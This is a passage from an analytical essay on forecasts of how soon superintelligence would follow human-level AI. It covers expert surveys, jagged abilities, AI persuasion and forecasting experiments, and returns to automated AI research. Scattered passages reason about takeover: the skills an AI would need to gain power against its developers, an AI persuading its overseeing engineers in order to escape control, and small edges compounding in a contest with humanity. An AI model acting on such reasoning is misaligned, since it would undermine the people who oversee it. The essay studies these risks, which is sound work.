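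She is reassured mostly because she doubts that HLMI will arrive at all. Whether this doubt counts as a belief in the gap depends on the definition of AGI. Suppose she also thinks that half of the futures with HLMI include a decisive advantage by 2100. On the weak definition, P(AGI) is 90% and P(advantage | AGI) is 15%. On the strong definition, they are 27% and 50%. Both pairs multiply to 13.5%, so the definition changes which factor reflects her doubt but doesn't change the risk.

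She can therefore describe herself as expecting AGI and a long gap, or as doubting human-level AI. The second description is more useful because it shows which evidence should change her mind. If AI systems started to acquire the skills she expects them to lack, she would have to raise her estimate of extinction risk, even if she learned nothing new about superintelligence.

FRI's sceptics are harder to misread in this way, because they gave a 90% chance to "powerful AI", which has to do far more than the weak Metaculus criteria require.

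### Does AI ever pass through an evenly human-level stage?

All of these definitions treat human-level AI as a single point, but AI does not improve at every skill at the same rate. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, when no program could hold a sensible conversation, and chess programs are now far better than any human player. Researchers call this uneven profile of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored a little under 60% overall on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but close to zero for storing long-term memories.

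The jaggedness of AI's abilities is an argument against any long gap. Suppose AI passes the human level in different skills at dates spread evenly over 20 years. When it matches people in the last skill, it will have been ahead of them in half of the others for ten years or more. If it kept improving during that time, it will by then be far above the human level in most skills. A machine at the human level in every skill may therefore never exist, and the first HLMI might already be superintelligent in most respects.

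AI researchers expect AI to become capable of different tasks at widely different dates. Respondents to the 2023 survey thought most of 39 listed tasks would become feasible within ten years. They gave 17 years for physically wiring a new house, 19 for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 22 for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. By 2026, AI systems were already proving new results in research mathematics, nearly two decades ahead of the mathematics forecast. The order was therefore partly wrong, but the spread may still be real.

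The argument assumes that AI continues to improve at a skill after it overtakes people. This is true of chess, but some tasks leave little room for improvement. A careful typist can transcribe a clear recording almost perfectly, so no machine can do much better. If many of the skills that matter were like this, AI could be better than people at all of them for years without being much better.

#### The last missing skills

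Defenders of a long gap can also reply that the last skills AI acquires may be the ones it most needs to gain power. An AI system that is brilliant at science but cannot keep a plan on course for a month, or notice when someone is deceiving it, would struggle to take over.

A single weakness can greatly limit how much AI speeds up a project. Suppose AI does 95% of the work a hundred times faster than people, while people do the other 5% at their usual speed. The project takes 0.05 + 0.95/100 of the original time, or just under 6%, so it goes about 17 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only 20 times faster. Once AI can do the last 5% as quickly as the rest, the speed-up jumps from about 17 times to 100.

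This supports the reply while the skill is missing, but it also implies that a system's power could rise suddenly when it acquires that skill. Under a strict definition of human-level AI, the years spent waiting for the last skill come before human-level AI, so they can't be part of a gap between it and superintelligence.

Grace and colleagues also asked 774 survey respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). Research and management skills would be very useful to an AI system trying to gain power, so these answers give the defenders some support, though mathematics now looks like a poor guess.

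OpenAI published more direct evidence in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed human intervention. A system working for its developers can get this help whenever it needs it, but one working against them would have to manage alone or get help from people who didn't understand what it was doing. This evidence suggests that the missing skills still limit what AI could do against its developers' wishes.

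However, the figure covers only successful tasks, and a brief correction counts as an intervention just as a rescue does. It also means that a substantial minority of the successes needed no help. The gap would be as long as sceptics require only if this dependence on help lasted for generations, and a single measurement from 2026 can't establish that.

If AI's remaining weaknesses lie in judgement and long, loosely defined projects, tests with clear right answers could miss them altogether. On 5 November 2026, METR reported on the pace of AI development at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR put that pace at very roughly twice that of previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. But it measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, which could rise quickly while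 those weaknesses persisted.

The argument from uneven abilities and the reply to it are compatible. AI may remain unable to dominate the world for a long time because it lacks a few important skills, and then become superintelligent soon after it acquires them. In that case, most of the delay comes before human-level AI in the strict sense. Someone who thinks that kind of AI has a 90% chance of arriving this century can't use that delay again to explain why it won't be dangerous.

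### How long do experts expect the gap to last?

AI Impacts has put the question to researchers most directly. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and gave some questions only to random subsets of them. Those asked about the gap had to imagine that HLMI existed. According to AI Impacts, the 2022 version asked whether AI would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within a given time after HLMI, and whether the rate of global technological improvement would dramatically increase, for example by a factor of ten. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions stayed the same. These were the answers in 2023:

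| Question | Median answer | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 281 |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after HLMI | 60% | 282 |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 298 |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 297 |
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 299 |

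The last row refers to a short argument that respondents read first. According to the argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong.

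Researchers therefore doubt that vastly superhuman AI will follow HLMI within two years, but think it more likely than not within 30. If we fit the exponential distribution from the previous section to the 30-year answer, the median gap is about 23 years. The fit is imperfect, since it gives a 6% chance within two years, while the respondents gave 10%. If HLMI arrives in 2047, the year by which respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving, the fitted distribution implies about an 80% chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2100.

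If 30% of decisive advantages end in catastrophe, the sceptics' low estimate allowed only a 0.44% chance of such an advantage by that date. Rivals or physical obstacles could prevent even vastly superhuman AI from gaining a decisive advantage, which may explain some of the difference. But the typical researcher expects superintelligence to take far less than the four centuries implied by the sceptics' date of 2450.

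These answers have hardly changed. The median probability of vastly superhuman AI within 30 years of HLMI rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and stayed there, while the median for within two years was 10% every time. Over the same period, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2047. Researchers now expect human-level AI sooner but don't expect a longer gap after it, so their forecasts leave more time this century for AI to go from human-level to vastly superhuman.

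#### How far to trust the answers

The survey's estimates may be unreliable, because they varied widely with how the question was asked. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked about every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the estimated year for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations", or that going through specific jobs first may have changed their expectations.

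Anyone who took the earlier date as the arrival of human-level AI and the later one as the arrival of something stronger would find a gap of nearly 70 years that comes mainly from the wording of the questions. The answers are also hard to reconcile. If HLMI arrives around 2047 and AI is probably vastly better at all professions within 30 years, AI that merely does every occupation better and more cheaply should not take until 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)*, a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that AI optimists are more likely to take part.

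Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues give a more reassuring account of participation. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, they found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

The next survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026), shows the same pattern. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the survey's 50% dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations, 56 years apart. The news report includes no new answers on how long vastly superhuman AI would take to follow HLMI. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

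Most of these researchers also don't share the sceptics' low estimate of the risk. In the 2024 survey, their median estimate was a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. This outcome is broader than the one in FRI's study, so the figures are not directly comparable, but 10% is more than 80 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

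#### Shorter estimates

Experts gave similar answers before the current wave of AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much shorter gap. A user of the site, casens (2021), asked in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI would be created. In November 2024, the median answer from 283 forecasters was 42.2 months. It had fallen to 29.9 months by July 2025 and was 32.6 months in October 2025, with 332 forecasters.

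This is surprising because the question starts from weak AGI, meaning a system that passes a few tests. The forecasters' median covers the whole period from then until superintelligence, yet it is far shorter than the researchers' estimate for the last part alone. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and many of them follow AI because they expect it to move fast, which may explain part of the difference.

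They are not all confident that the gap will be short, though. In July 2025 the middle half of the Metaculus distribution ran from 8 months to 10 years, with a 12.1% probability of a gap longer than 50 years. Even if every gap that long lasted past 2100 and made extinction impossible before then, this would reduce the risk by only about an eighth. The sceptics' estimate requires all their reasons together to reduce it more than a hundredfold.

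The shortest estimates come from people who expect AI to automate AI research. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a single year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. But in July 2026 they added that newer data suggested a pace closer to 75%.

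By November, Kokotajlo was predicting an intelligence explosion in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thought that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Much of the new alarm is based on METR's report about Anthropic, which redacted the report's most important data as commercially sensitive. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion objected that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

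## Do the gains from greater intelligence run out near the human level?

Forecasts of a short gap assume that AI will keep improving after it matches people, and that the improvement will matter. AI ability might instead level off at about the human level, as in the ceiling version of the gap argument. Or it might keep rising while each increase achieves less in the world, because even a brilliant system can't predict how a war or an election will turn out. People often confuse these two possibilities, but they require different evidence. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is evidence against a ceiling, at least in chess, but it isn't evidence about whether better thinking would help anyone win an election.

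### Why AI might stop near the human level

The best argument for a ceiling is that a language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so much of its skill comes from theirs. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that AI's abilities jumped recently because models absorbed knowledge that people had built up over millennia and put online. He thinks models have now absorbed most of it, so further training on the same material will add less and less. A model that learns only by imitating people may match the best of them and then stop improving. Unlike most arguments for a ceiling, this one explains why it would lie near the human level.

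But a system that copies many people can surpass each of them. A model that knew medicine, law and chemistry as well as a specialist in each would have broader expertise than any individual. AI can also learn from things other than human writing. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of protein structure prediction, where human efforts levelled off at about 40% accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories.

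A defender of the ceiling can reply that these tasks give clear feedback. A game has a winner, and a computer can check a formal proof. Many skills that would help an AI system gain power, such as judging whether a general will stay loyal, offer little such feedback. Suppose one negotiating strategy works 50% of the time and another 55%. Someone would need to try each about 1,600 times to tell reliably which is better. A game-playing program can play that many games quickly, but few governments have ever held that many comparable negotiations.

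But people also have little feedback to learn from. A diplomat learns from one career and from reading about other people's, while an AI system could pool the experience of millions of conversations. Scarce feedback would stop machines at the human level only if brains already learned as much as possible from each example, and nobody has shown that they do.

The design of current systems might also limit them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy list several people who doubt that current methods will scale, but reply that the leading systems of 2023 showed no sign of reaching a limit. Walsh (2016) observes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that machine-learning algorithms often reach a level of performance on a task that no amount of tuning improves. But a design that can't reach the human level only delays human-level AI, and there is no obvious reason why a better design should then stop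 just above that level.

All these arguments also need an explanation of why human intelligence would happen to be close to the limit for machines. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A data centre can use millions of times as much power and be as large as its owner can afford. Walsh doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, but he accepts that the physical limits on electronic machines are probably much higher than those on brains. He expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. He also warns that faster hardware isn't enough, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess.

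Walsh sees no reason to believe either that human intelligence is close to whatever limit exists or that the limit is far above it. The limit could therefore be just above the human level, but none of these considerations makes that likely.

### Where AI has already passed people

Chess has a ceiling, because perfect play exists, but it is further above the best human players than chess players once expected. David Levy, a chess master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a handicap of one pawn would at first have put people ahead of the machines again. The best programs can now give up the equivalent of about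 2.4 pawns, so the best human players are at least that far below perfect play.

Mathematics is a harder test, and AI has improved at it much faster. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath problem set, and the best AI score at the time was about 5%. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The model then solved the only problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best systems.

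The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. But the corrections can explain only a little of the rise. Even if 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, an overall score of 5% would mean only about 9% on the rest.

A perfect score on such a test can't show how far AI has surpassed people. The experts who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so a system that solves them all has matched those experts across many fields at once. New results are better evidence that AI has surpassed people. For example, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

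The test also leaves out much of what researchers do, such as choosing a question worth asking, noticing that the data are faulty and deciding when to abandon an approach. Heylighen cites early evidence from Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. This evidence comes from only two case studies, but it fits the idea that AI advances more slowly where answers are hard to check.

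Chess, Go, protein structure prediction and mathematics all provide clear feedback, so success at them can't rule out a ceiling that applies only to tasks without it. That success does show that machine learning systems have no general tendency to stop improving at the human level.

Heylighen also offers a more general reason to expect a limit. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to examine. Real life offers many more possibilities than chess, so he concludes that no system, however intelligent, could work out how to remove every obstacle to its goals. But chess programs beat every human player without examining all those sequences, because they use good rules of thumb to decide which moves deserve attention. Similarly, an AI system seeking power would only need better plans than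 its opponents, and these could be far from the best possible. Walsh thinks there are limits to how good such rules of thumb can get, but he gives no reason to place those limits near the human level.

### How uncertainty limits what intelligence can achieve

Even a perfect reasoner can't predict something that the available information doesn't determine. In some systems, small errors of measurement also grow so fast that better information helps very little. Weather is the standard example. Suppose, with invented figures, that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If the error at the start is e, the error after t days is e × 2^(t/2). If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, it remains useful for

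T = 2 × log₂(E/e) days.

| Starting error, as a share of the error that makes the forecast useless | Days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 |
| 0.1% | 19.9 |
| 0.01% | 26.6 |
| 0.001% | 33.2 |

Each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by only about 6.6 days. Forecasting a year ahead would require measurements about 10⁵³ times more precise than those in the first row. A more intelligent forecaster might choose better measurements and extract more information from them, but could not change how fast the errors grow.

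A limit on prediction constrains less than it may seem to, because someone who can keep acting doesn't have to see far ahead. A person balancing a broom on one hand corrects it several times a second without knowing where it will be in a minute. Broad patterns can also be predictable when details aren't. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. It is also unclear how well the weather example applies to politics or war, because nobody has a comparable measure of how fast errors grow there.

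#### "AI as Normal Technology"

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but spread slowly and stayed under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far surpass people at chess, and attribute this to speed. They argue that many other areas have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

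In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into limits of computation, limits of knowledge and limits intrinsic to the task, and argues that most tasks aren't like chess. A faster machine can overcome a limit of computation, but no machine can overcome an intrinsic one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people can't easily tell which kind of limit they face. Speed was not the main obstacle in predicting protein structures, yet human performance had levelled off far below what was possible.

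Narayanan and Kapoor also make testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

They consider power, the ability to change one's environment, more important than intelligence, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI's help. In a later restatement on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they added that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to AI systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this comparison credits people with every improvement in AI. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone.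 According to the essay, the person has added nothing since about 2013.

Heylighen uses Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to dismiss extinction scenarios. He argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in an uncertain world, so computing power alone is unlikely to give AI the near-omniscience these scenarios assume. For example, no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because the necessary data don't exist. But an AI system could gain power without near-omniscience if it predicted and planned better than the people opposing it. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is more relevant to the gap argument because it compares AI with people.

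### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a British policy issue. They then discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

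The human persuaders had strong incentives, as the best in each expert group could win up to £1,000. One group came from roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. For a later experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

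| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI models in the same experiment, while the other leads combine all three experiments. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

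In the fourth experiment, AI competed against 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per participant and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

#### Where the advantage comes from

AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write short messages at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness. Accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate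 ones.

This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who already made an exception for tasks where speed matters. It suggests that AI has not found arguments that people cannot resist. But AI normally has no reason to slow down, so in text conversations an advantage from speed is just as useful as one from deeper insight. The speed advantage may be smaller in speech, because nobody can take in 294 spoken words in a second.

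The experiments also don't quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interest. People can change their minds about a policy without acting against their interest. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs them money, but many donors are glad to have given. The prediction could still be right about large sacrifices, but the general claim that trained people are near the limit of persuasion now looks wrong for text.

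#### Are these margins large enough to give AI power?

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A new donation test about four and a half months after the original one found no lasting effect from either AI or the human persuaders.

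If a political campaign used AI to hold one such conversation with a tenth of the electorate, AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points would shift average opinion by only 0.15 points more than human persuaders could. That would matter only in an extremely close vote. AI's larger advantage is in how many people it can reach. Five million 14-minute conversations would take nearly 600 people a year of full-time work, while AI could hold many of them at once. The campaign would still need voters willing to talk for that long, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were paid to do so.

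An AI system trying to escape control might need to persuade only a few people, such as the engineers who oversee it. Average effects on survey participants are a poor guide to whether it could, because an engineer would have far more at stake and might expect manipulation. But participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up, which is troubling for anyone who relies on engineers to notice deception.

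### AI against expert forecasters

Experts have long doubted that machines could compete with people at forecasting world events. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* calls the field an "algorithm-unfriendly domain", because the data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable. AI has since come close to the best human forecasters. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives rough scores on a scale where an average person gets 0 and a perfect forecaster gets 100. The best AI forecaster scores about 30, professional human forecasters about 35, and the best human team, under ideal conditions, 40 to 50.

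An AI system has also won a seasonal Metaculus forecasting cup for the first time. Luck affects who wins a single season, so one win shows that AI can compete with the best entrants, but not that it is reliably better.

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks people may already be near the limit of how well anyone can forecast. In that study, the markets were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models for sports and 6% more accurate for film revenues. A reply on Astral Codex Ten is that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, for example by using salary caps to make teams equal. On the geopolitical questions that dominate Metaculus, professionals improve on a guess of 50% by about three times as much as the markets did in sport.

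To estimate how much room is left for gains, Astral Codex Ten supposes that AI surpasses the best people by the same margin as in some earlier improvement. In the last column of this table, a market of skilled forecasters gives an event a 50% chance, and the event then happens.

| AI's improvement is as large as that from | Best possible score | Average probability AI would give the event |
|---|---|---|
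| Simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| Professional forecasters to the best human team | 65 | 56% |
| The best human chess players to near-perfect play | 85 | 62% |

Astral Codex Ten admits that these are rough guesses based on analogies. If they are right, AI could do much better than people and still often be wrong. The room for improvement may be larger on some questions. For example, whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 might depend mainly on facts about technology and economics that a sufficiently intelligent forecaster could work out.

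*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting. By Astral Codex Ten's scores, AI is still slightly behind the professionals and further behind the best team, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor stressed. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that AI has built-in advantages on some test questions, such as those about share prices and temperatures, which have plenty of past data. Questions about new political crises, which have little data, test something different. This difference is real, though Good Judgment has a reason to stress it because it has clients for its own forecasts.

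### What a small edge is worth

Even if AI becomes only slightly better than people at forecasting, the gain could be valuable. According to *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, someone whose forecasts are consistently a few per cent better than most people's can make billions on stock markets. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* argues that governments' fortunes could also shift significantly if policymakers predicted events a little more accurately.

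The outcome of a contest depends on how the two sides compare. Astral Codex Ten notes that if the best chess players were 99% of the way to perfect play and AI were 99.9% of the way, AI might still win every game. In absolute terms, the AI would have gained almost nothing from its greater intelligence.

A small edge can make up for a large disadvantage in resources. Suppose two players split 100 chips between them and play for one chip per round until one of them has all 100. If they are equally good, a player who starts with 10 chips has a 10% chance of winning everything. If that player has a 54% chance of winning each round, the chance of winning everything rises to 80%. For a player who starts with one chip, the same edge raises it from 1% to 15%.

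This result depends on playing many small rounds. If the players bet 10 chips at a time, the player who starts with 10 has only about a 19% chance of winning all the chips. A few large events might decide a struggle between AI and humanity, and people could stop competing or get equally good advice from other AI systems. But if an AI system could keep competing for money, influence and computing power over many years, being right slightly more often than its rivals could be enough to win.

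## Would AI that does AI research close the gap quickly?

AI research is a contest in which a small edge could grow, because whoever does it better gets a better researcher for the next round. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this feedback, and so do the forecasts in which superintelligence follows human-level AI within a year or two. In the simplest version, a company has a fixed number of chips and an AI system that can do its researchers' jobs:

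1. The company runs many copies of the system and sets them to work on AI research.
2. The copies find better algorithms, which make AI cheaper to run or more capable for the same amount of computing.
3. With these algorithms, the same chips support a larger or more capable workforce of AI researchers.
4. This workforce looks for the next improvements.

These steps don't guarantee that progress speeds up, although I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Each round also uses up ideas, and the improvements that remain are harder to find. For example, a company can remove the duplicated text from its training data only once. Progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

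In 2016 Walsh doubted that the loop would start. He argued that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's own ability to do it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but people had made every improvement to deep learning itself. AI has since contributed too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1%. So the loop exists, and the dispute is now about how strong it is.

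### When does progress accelerate?

Economists measure the strength of the loop by the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing yields.

Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce. By the definition of r, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for efficiency to double, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. If the first doubling takes a time T, the doubling that follows n earlier ones takes

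T × 2^(n(1/r − 1)).

At r = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last but only 0.71 times as long. If the first takes a year, all the later ones together take at most about 2.4 more years, however many there are. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last and twice as long, so four doublings take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 years. The table shows how long larger gains would take if the first doubling took a year and no new chips were added.

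| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Millionfold gain (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 21 years | 106 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 1,000 years | about a million years |

Taken literally, the formula makes efficiency infinite after 3.4 years at r = 2. Real limits would stop the process long before that, since every task needs some minimum amount of computing, but efficiency could still rise a great deal first. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, or more than nine doublings, between 2019 and 2026.

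The formula also assumes that r never changes. Even r = 0.5 allows unlimited, though very slow, growth. Walsh's example of a bounded gain, in which each improvement is half as large as the last, would require r to fall towards zero.

Some parts of AI research look like Walsh's example. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it use more than twice as much. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress on one part can stall because of another. If two necessary steps each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. AI would therefore speed up progress for a while, until the step it can't improve accounts for nearly all the cost.

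None of this shows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) reports one guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company might start with 30,000 AI systems that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people. After a millionfold gain in software, it might have 30 million superintelligent researchers that think 120 times as fast as people. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses an average one. A millionfold gain is roughly 20 doublings, so this guess puts superintelligence about that far beyond human-level AI, though nobody can test it yet.

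### What do estimates of r say?

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects the published estimates and adds a new one. Two of the earlier papers come from the research organisation Forethought, one by Davidson and Houlden and the other Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Researchers working with Epoch AI wrote the others, Erdil and colleagues in 2024 and Ho and Whitfill in 2025.

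| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

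Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The data are also poor. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve run from 1.5 times to ten times a year, depending partly on the size of the models and on which parts of AI development the estimate covers. If research effort triples every year, the lowest estimate implies an r of about 0.4 and the highest an r of 2.1. Researchers often have to measure research effort by a company's total headcount, which includes salespeople and lawyers.

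Tadepalli also thinks that a single r misses the difference between two kinds of progress. AI can do a larger share of research tasks, or it can do more work per unit of computing on the tasks it can already do. Without this distinction, the simple model implies that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible. An explosion requires fast enough progress of both kinds. If the share stops growing, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research, however efficient AI becomes at the rest. Without efficiency gains, a fixed amount of computing has to cover more and more tasks as the share grows.

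Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate the share of tasks that AI can do. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. If long research tasks are about as common as they are among METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This progress looks fast enough for an explosion, with a value of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. Progress in making AI work cheaper is more likely to fall short, with a value of 1.07. An explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

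Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how widely the published estimates vary. How fast AI work gets cheaper accounts for most of the uncertainty that any one input could resolve. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

Whether r is just above or just below 1 makes little difference to the length of the gap. If the first doubling takes one year, a thousandfold gain takes about 8 years at r = 1.07 and about 10 at r = 0.99. Only the first counts as an explosion, but neither would support a low risk estimate that depends on the gap lasting until 2100.

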